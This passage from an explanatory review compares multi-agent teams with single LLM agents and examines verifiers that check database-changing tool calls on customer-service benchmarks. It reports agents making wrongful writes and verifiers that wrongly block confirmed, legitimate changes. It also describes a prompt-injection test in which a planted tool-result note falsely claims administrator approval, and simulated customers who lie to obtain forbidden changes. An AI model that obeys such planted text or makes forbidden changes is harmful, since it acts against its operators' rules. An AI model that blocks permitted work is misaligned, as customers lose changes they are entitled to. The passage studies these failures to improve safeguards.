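Adding agents may not help even when a single agent scores poorly, because the agents in a team also have to tell each other what they know. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of this communication by dividing each task into the same sequence of subtasks for two systems. In one, a single agent did every subtask and kept the full record, while in the other, a separate agent did each subtask and passed a short summary to the next. Both systems had the same maximum number of steps, though not necessarily the same number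 of tokens.

Their theory describes the gain from replacing a full record $M$ with a summary $m$ as

$$G = H(M \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(m).$$

The first term is the amount of material the summary leaves out, which the next worker no longer has to read. The second is the useful information the summary loses, $\Delta(m)$, multiplied by a weight $\beta$ that grows with the model's ability. Shorter records help weak models because long ones distract them. A strong model can find what it needs in the long record, so a summary helps it little and the lost information hurts its performance more.

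The table shows the team's lead over the single agent with the same subtasks, in percentage points. The models run from weakest to strongest.

| Task | What the summary has to carry | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Collecting facts (WideSearch) | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | Little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
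| Shopping (WebShop) | Prices, features, pages seen | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Travel plans, strict constraints | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | Exact IDs, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

Teams led in all nine comparisons where a short summary was enough, and the strongest model lost in all three where it wasn't. The pattern is clear, but the theory behind it is hard to test because Yu and colleagues judged how much information a summary had to include from each task's structure and never measured $\beta$. They did test one part directly by deleting necessary details from the summaries. On the household tasks, success fell by 1.5 points with each of the two weaker models and 5.2 with the strongest, so the missing details mattered a little.

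The comparison also somewhat overstates the teams' advantage, because making a single agent follow a fixed list of subtasks can hurt its performance. On the household tasks with Qwen3.5-27B, the team beat the agent that had to follow a list by 2.3 points, but an ordinary agent scored 90.3% to the team's 89.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the team still led an ordinary agent by 18 points.

These results also complicate the 45% rule. An ordinary agent running Qwen3.5-27B met the strict travel constraints 43.3% of the time, just under the threshold, so a team should have helped. Instead, splitting the plan among separate workers lowered the score by 23 points. For the airline, agents might safely hand off a refund decision in one line giving the fare, the booking date and the insurance. Rebooking a family across three connecting flights would require many exact details, so one agent should probably keep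 them all.

### How many agents?

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of one to eight copies of the same model, varying only the team size. The copies took turns in a discussion for three rounds, and then the first copy wrote the answer. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding agents made the results steadily worse. With models of 70 or 72 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise to a peak and then fall.

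A longer discussion also gives each agent more to read, which could explain the fall. To test this, the researchers added neutral filler so that the total length was the same for every team size. Qwen2.5-72B's score in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. They conclude that coordination caused the fall, not the length of the text. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the test had 17 questions, each run three times, and the fall from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51.

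The peak also follows partly from the definition. Li and colleagues describe the rise and fall as a law for teams that are "sufficiently driven", meaning that at least two team sizes do as well as the single agent. This condition excludes teams that only get worse as they grow. The cost grew with the square of the number of agents, and the questions required no tools, so the study doesn't establish a best team size for the airline.

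Other work also suggests that adding agents helps only up to a point. When Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the debating team using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* that larger systems were more accurate only if the model was good enough, and that accuracy eventually fell as systems grew, partly because of timeouts.

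Teams need capable models and yet help capable models least. Both can be true if agents have to be good enough to use one another's contributions but still fail often enough to need them. Even then, extra agents add little if they all make the same mistakes. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.3, ten agents provide only as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of agents can provide more than 3.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence.

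Johnson and Abshire found no benefit from larger teams, even when the agents had tools and a real instrument to control. In their microscope comparison, one- and two-agent systems had a similar range of pass rates across five models, but the single agents used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test. Three agents brought no consistent improvement, so the researchers left that design out of their later experiments. They didn't equalise the budgets, but matching the teams' results with fewer tokens is good evidence against a gain from adding agents, even if the benchmark's limits on time and calls lowered the teams' scores.

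### Large teams of frontier models

AI companies now run much bigger teams than these experiments did. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents together, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can divide a task among up to 300 subagents, up from 100 in K2.5. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran 16 agents in parallel and had them claim jobs from a shared list. This worked until they all hit the same bug and got in one another's way. The documentation for Claude Code's agent teams warns that each added agent raises costs and that returns diminish beyond a handful. These accounts show that large teams can do useful work, but not that they do more than a single agent would with the same budget.

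Dividing a coding job between just two agents can also go badly wrong. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work". She attributes this to a lack of social intelligence rather than a lack of coding skill.

Studies that compare teams with a baseline of repeated samples or a matched budget have mostly had negative results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined eight studies with such a baseline and found that teams scored lower on average in every one, by 4.2 points overall. Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens and found little advantage for teams outside very small budgets, but Jwalapuram and colleagues found a large gain for a team designed by hand for one kind of problem.

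The most impressive positive result concerns extremely long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a separate call. No single agent comes close to this. An agent that averaged one mistake per million steps would have only a 37% chance of finishing such a task without an error. An agent working in one long context would probably do much worse, because its record keeps growing and it has more chances to overlook something.

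This is consistent with the theoretical argument against teams, which holds only for a single agent that uses its context perfectly. When a long record makes an agent less accurate, splitting the work into short, separate contexts can help more than the lost information hurts, especially if each step needs only a few facts about the current state. But the gain may not require several agents, since a single agent might get the same benefit if its harness cleared everything except those facts from its context after every step.

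## Do extra agents prevent wrongful actions?

A team of agents that completes no more tasks than a single agent could still be worth its cost if it made fewer harmful mistakes. If one agent plans a cancellation, another carries it out and a third knows the fare rules, each has a chance to stop a mistaken cancellation before it reaches the database. Researchers have tested both dividing the whole job among several agents and keeping a single agent but adding a checker for its risky actions.

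### Three agents at the service desk

Yang and Shi tested the divided version on τ²-bench in October 2026. In their team, only the orchestrator talks to the customer, and only the database agent can call tools. A policy advisor answers the orchestrator's questions and quotes the relevant rules. They compared this team with the benchmark's standard single agent, using six small and mid-sized models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. Including side experiments, the study covers about 7,950 simulated conversations.

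Each combination of model and domain had 50 tasks, which each system attempted three times. The team worked under the shared token limit described earlier. Sixteen combinations ran as planned, and 13 of those passed basic checks, such as having few model calls cut off midway. The table shows completion rates for those 13, with the single agent's score first.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
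|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 42.7% → 45.3% | 68.0% → 44.7% | 32.7% → 19.3% |
| gpt-5-mini | 74.7% → 58.0% | 76.0% → 48.0% | 77.3% → 66.0% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 78.7% → 62.7% | 77.3% → 41.3% | 34.0% → 12.0% |
| gemini-3-flash | 80.7% → 55.3% | 80.0% → 25.3% | 91.3% → 10.7% |
| qwen3.5-4b | | | 94.7% → 23.3% |

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations and tied in the other, gpt-5-nano on airline tasks. Kim and colleagues' 45% rule predicts a gain for the two telecom combinations where the single agent scored about a third, but the team lost 13 and 22 points there. The rule was right about all ten combinations where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, but simply predicting that the single agent always wins would have been right about those too. The results vary too much between combinations to show whether the loss grows as the single agent gets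 better.

Episodes in which the team ran out of tokens account for 74% of its average loss. The orchestrator plans before each assignment, so it has to replan whenever the customer supplies something new.

### Fewer wrongful writes, or fewer actions?

Yang and Shi put each failed episode into the first of these classes that fits:

- **Wrongful write:** the agent changed the database on a task whose reference solution contains no change.
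- **Budget exhausted:** the system ran out of tokens.
- **Inaction:** the reference solution contains a change, but the agent made none.
- **Other:** any other failure, such as making the wrong change when a change was needed.

The table gives the totals for the 13 combinations, with 1,950 episodes for each system.

| Outcome | Single agent | Team | Change per 100 episodes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
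| Passed | 1,362 | 768 | −30.5 (−43.6 to −18.6) |
| Wrongful write | 55 | 43 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.2) |
| Budget exhausted | 0 | 666 | +34.2 (+24.5 to +44.3) |
| Inaction | 126 | 268 | +7.3 (+3.7 to +11.8) |
| Other | 407 | 205 | −10.4 (−17.0 to −4.3) |

The fall from 55 to 43 wrongful writes could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the airline would have completed about 50 fewer requests for each wrongful write it avoided.

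But this isn't good evidence that a team has no effect on wrongful writes. Only 43 of the 150 tasks allow a wrongful write under this definition, which leaves 564 informative episodes per system. The interval for the change includes both eliminating almost all 55 wrongful writes and increasing them by about 40%.

The total also combines changes in opposite directions. Summed by model, wrongful writes fell from 40 to 19 for gpt-5-nano but rose from 15 to 24 across the other four models. Dividing the work among agents may help a weak model that often breaks the rules but give a better model more ways to go wrong. This pattern was found after the fact in small numbers, so it needs a separate test.

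The clearest fall came from gpt-5-nano on airline tasks.

| Outcome in 150 episodes | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 64 | 68 |
| Wrongful write | 28 | 14 |
| Budget exhausted | 0 | 23 |
| Inaction | 10 | 22 |
| Other | 48 | 23 |

The team halved wrongful writes and tied on completions, but inaction and exhaustion rose by a combined 35 episodes. Counting only wrongful writes or only completions would miss that increase. The airline might still prefer the team, because an employee can pick up an unfinished request more easily than reverse a refund. However, the lower count of wrongful writes doesn't show that the team judged requests better, since a system that stops early has fewer chances to make a forbidden change. The orchestrator consulted the policy advisor in only 17 of the 150 episodes, so the advice can't explain most of the fall.

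A team that stops early can also pass and raise its completion rate, as the do-nothing agent did. Across the four airline combinations, 13% to 39% of the episodes that ran out of tokens still passed.

Yang and Shi used a judge model to catch forbidden promises as well as forbidden actions. It found at least one of these in 27 of the single agent's 415 passing airline episodes (6.5%) and 17 of the team's 332 (5.1%). The difference is small, and nobody compared the judge's verdicts with human labels.

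### What the team was missing

The study's main limitation as a test of the hypothesis is that no agent had the job of approving changes. Yang and Shi designed the database agent to carry out orders without a veto, although in practice it refused some of them. The advisor gave advice only when the orchestrator asked for it, which happened in 7 to 21 of every 150 episodes with the two GPT models. With gemini-3-flash, the orchestrator asked in nearly every episode, yet that model's wrongful writes on telecom tasks rose from 2 to 11. Yang and Shi also outline a version in which the advisor can veto orders and messages, but they didn't test it.

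The team also did worse because the orchestrator could not see the tool descriptions. Only 25% of its write orders went through as issued, while the preregistered plan required 90%. The database agent corrected the argument names in 19% of the orders and refused or diverted 41%. Some of the inaction and exhaustion therefore probably came from failed orders passing back and forth, which a better-designed team could avoid.

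Three side experiments help to narrow down the cause of the lost completions.

| Experiment | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No token limit, on the three combinations at or below 45% | One loss of 22 points became a tie, a loss of 13 became a loss of 10, and the airline tie remained | That the limit alone kept the team from beating a weak single agent |
| A different simulated customer, on three airline combinations | The two Gemini models lost 19 and 29 points (16 and 25 before), while gpt-5-nano gained 10 | That the Gemini losses came from one unusual simulator |
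| A single agent that plans and reviews in one context, under the team's token limit | It beat the team by 24 and 8 points on two telecom combinations and tied on airline | That planning and reviewing were themselves the problem |

Yang and Shi ran the experiment without a token limit only where the single agent was weak, which leaves an important gap. The largest losses occurred with stronger models, some of which ran out of tokens in more than half of their episodes, so removing the limit might have helped them more. It would also have required many more tokens, since the team that matched the single agent used 5.5 times the single agent's median.

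Part of the planning agent's lead over the team may also come from its access to the tool descriptions.

### Guarding the steps that change something

A more economical approach is to leave the single agent alone until it is about to change something. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, give the statistical case for this. They counted the state-changing calls in each τ-bench episode, $M$, and in a successful reference, $M^\star$, and did the same for lookups, $N$ and $N^\star$. They then fitted

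$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = \alpha + \beta_1\,|M - M^\star| + \beta_2\,|N - N^\star|.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each additional mismatch in state-changing calls cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for a mismatch in lookups. A 50% chance of success would therefore fall to about 4% after one more state-changing mismatch. On retail tasks, the reductions in odds were 92% and 9%. The paper's abstract assigns the 96% and 92% figures to the wrong domains.

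Much of this follows from τ-bench's scoring rule. It compares final databases, so an extra cancellation usually fails the task, while an extra lookup changes nothing. The formula also treats a missing change the same as an extra one, so it doesn't distinguish wrongful action from inaction. The result still supports focusing checks on state-changing calls, which make up only 14% to 18% of steps.

Their safeguard does three things. Before a state-changing call, an auxiliary model restates the proposed action in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The auxiliary model also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and replaces old parts of the conversation with summaries. Cuadron and colleagues tested it on the original τ-bench and on a version with corrected tasks. On the corrected version, completion changed as follows:

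| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

These gains are in task completion, and the study doesn't count wrongful actions. It limited every episode to 30 turns but didn't match token use. It's also unclear whether reminders need a second agent. On airline tasks with Qwen3, reminders alone added 10 points, the confirmation step alone added nearly 11, and both together added almost 21. On retail tasks, each did better alone than the two did together.

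Asking the customer also catches only some kinds of errors. Customers know which credit card they want to use, but they may not know the cancellation rules, and a customer who wants a refund will approve one whether or not the rules allow it. The simulated customer works from hidden instructions that describe the outcome the task's author wanted, so a confirmation can give the agent a hint about the right answer. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to real customers.

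### A verifier that can say no

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested something much closer to the original hypothesis. Whenever the agent tries to change the database, a second copy of the same model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It either allows the call or blocks it and explains what the agent should do next, such as offering insurance and getting a clear yes before booking. The second copy does not check lookups.

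A program that checks actions against the airline policy has to read the conversation, because 29 of the policy's 43 requirements depend on what the customer wrote or on an earlier lookup. For example, two identical cancellation calls can require opposite decisions if only one customer consented, so a program given only the call will get one wrong.

The table shows pass^4, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts, without and with the verifier.

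| Agent | All 50 airline tasks | 24 tasks that require a refusal | 26 tasks that require a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 19% → 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 23% → 23% |

The gains of 6 to 12 points came mostly from refusals. Across the three agents, 20 tasks became reliable and 5 stopped being reliable, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). Among tasks that required a change, only 7 became reliable and 5 stopped being reliable.

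Kang and colleagues' logs provide an approximate measure of wrongful writes, though this wasn't the study's main measure. On the refusal tasks, the three agents attempted 37 changes with the verifier in place. The verifier blocked 35, and the airline's software rejected the other two, one because a gift card's balance was too low and the other because the flight didn't exist. None of the 288 episodes ended in a wrongful write. In a separate test, the researchers planted a false note in the tool results stating that an administrator had pre-approved the customer. Forbidden changes then reached the database in 11 of 96 episodes without the verifier and 2 of 96 with it.

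The verifier was far less selective on the tasks that required a change, where it blocked 352 of 784 attempts (45%). Many of those blocks may have been justified because the agent had skipped a step, but others were plainly wrong. In one case, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", and the verifier blocked the call because the reply wasn't the literal word "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four attempts without the verifier, but only once with it.

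The agents usually recovered because each block came with an explanation. ToolGuard, an earlier system of fixed code checks, gives much less help. It blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, and Claude's score on the tasks that required a change fell from 50% to 19%. The effect was even worse when a simpler LLM verifier, without the checklist, could not read the conversation. GPT-5.4 then passed 99% of single attempts at refusal tasks, and the verifier would look almost perfect if judged only by wrongful writes. But GPT-5.4 passed none of its 104 attempts at the other tasks.

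Some of the benefit might come from taking a second look. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 review each of its own proposed changes with the same policy and checklist. Its score rose by 4 points, compared with 12 when a separate verifier did the review. That favours a separate verifier, but the difference is four tasks out of 50, and the test covered one model and one way of asking for the review.

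The runs with and without the verifier didn't use equal compute, but the extra compute is unlikely to explain the gain. The verifier added only 7% to 21% to the cost, which is less than the cost of one more full attempt, let alone the several needed for a vote. It also added 13 to 45 seconds to the average conversation. The only substantial gain so far is on the airline tasks. On retail and telecom, the verifier improved the overall score by about one task in 114 each.

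The verifier helped a weaker agent more. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 20% to 36% when another copy of itself checked its work. This result and the fall in gpt-5-nano's wrongful writes both suggest that checking is most useful where the agent often breaks the rules.

### Blocking and guiding

A verifier that acts only when the agent proposes a change can't help an agent that never proposes one. *PolicyGuide*, by the same researchers, addresses this with a flowchart of the policy. Before the agent answers each customer message, the verifier locates the conversation in the flowchart and gives the agent the next required step. With GPT-5.4 on telecom tasks, pass^4 rose from 19% to 61%, compared with 20% for the verifier that only blocks. On tasks that required a change, pass^4 rose from 4% to 55%.

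Forbidden changes also fell when a verifier was added. In 20 airline tasks, each attempted four times, simulated customers lied about their eligibility. They obtained a forbidden change in 16 of 80 attempts (20%) without a verifier, 10 (12.5%) with the blocking verifier and 7 (8.7%) with the guiding one. The difference between the two verifiers could easily be chance. On ordinary refusal tasks, the guiding verifier was slightly less reliable than the blocking one (92% against 100%).

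These results suggest that a verifier can reduce both wrongful actions and inaction if it tells the agent how to proceed. But the verifier cost about $0.40 per conversation, while GPT-5.4's airline conversations in the earlier study cost about $0.05 each without one, so a fairer comparison would give a single agent several times the budget. The researchers did test the agent with the flowchart but no verifier. It scored 32.5% on 40 telecom tasks, compared with 25% for the ordinary agent and 67.5% with the verifier, so access to the flowchart doesn't explain most of the gain.

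A reviewer can also cause new failures. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had one copy of GPT-4o review another's tool calls before execution, for up to five rounds. The average τ²-bench score rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, but only telecom improved, and airline and retail scores fell slightly. Policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of failures, while excessive talk rose from 10% to 27%. Converted to shares of all episodes, violations fell from about 16% to 8%, and talk-related failures rose from about 5% to 12%.

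Ta and colleagues propose reporting both the share of wrong responses that a reviewer corrects and the share of right responses that it spoils. On single tool calls, their best hand-prompted reviewer corrected 36.8% of wrong responses and spoiled 11.7% of right ones. By the same break-even calculation as for debating agents, a reviewer with these rates should raise an agent's accuracy only if it starts below 76%. Their agent was between 85% and 91% accurate without the reviewer, and its accuracy still rose with it, so the published rates can't describe the whole test. Reporting both rates is still a good way to compare reviewers.

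The table summarises what each comparison held equal and what it counted.

| Study | Was compute matched? | Were wrongful actions counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Shi | The team had a token limit well above the single agent's typical use | Yes, on tasks that require no change |
| Cuadron and colleagues | Turns only | No |
| Kang and colleagues | No, but the extra cost was small | Partly, through blocked calls and the planted-note test |
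| *PolicyGuide* | No, and the extra cost was large | Yes, with manipulative customers |
| Ta and colleagues | No | As a share of failures |

### Which actions are worth checking?

A company could simply have a verifier check every change, but the benefit may depend on the kind of call. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, measure this with randomisation inside each episode. Whenever the agent proposes an eligible tool call, the software flips a fair coin to decide whether a reviewer sees it. If $h$ is everything on record up to that point and $Y$ the final result, the effect of a review is

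$$b(h) = E[Y \mid h, \text{review}] - E[Y \mid h, \text{no review}],$$

with later calls still subject to the coin. Averaging over all proposed cancellations, for instance, shows whether reviewing a cancellation helps. To find the benefit of reviewing every cancellation, an evaluator can't just add these effects up, because one review changes what the agent does next.

In τ-bench's retail domain, the estimated effect of reviews on task success was positive for several kinds of order-handling call. In ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, the effect varied with the agent and the capability under test, and sometimes appeared harmful. Both measured task performance, but an evaluator could use the same design with wrongful writes as the outcome $Y$.

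Another option is to call in a supervisor only when something looks wrong. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a supervisor agent to an existing team. A simple program alerts it when a tool returns an error, an agent repeats itself or a tool's output is very long. Even with the extra agent, the team used 30% fewer tokens on GAIA, and its success rate stayed at 50.9%. But the study didn't count wrongful actions, and none of the three triggers would detect a forbidden cancellation that goes through without an error.

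*Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes deciding how strict the checker should be by setting a minimum level of safety, then choosing the threshold that meets it and lets through the most correct actions. It puts safety first because an agent can try again after a mistaken block, while a wrongful change may be permanent.

How well a checker works depends on how often the agent recovers after a legitimate change is blocked. Suppose an airline's agent would make 28 wrongful writes and 500 legitimate changes in 1,000 requests, and a checker stops 25 of the wrongful writes but also blocks 50 of the legitimate changes. If the agent recovers from 80% of the mistaken blocks, 10 customers don't get the change they were entitled to; if it recovers from only 20%, 40 don't. The checker would be worth having in the first case even if a wrongful write did no more harm than an unfinished request. In the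 second case, it would cause more failures than it prevents.
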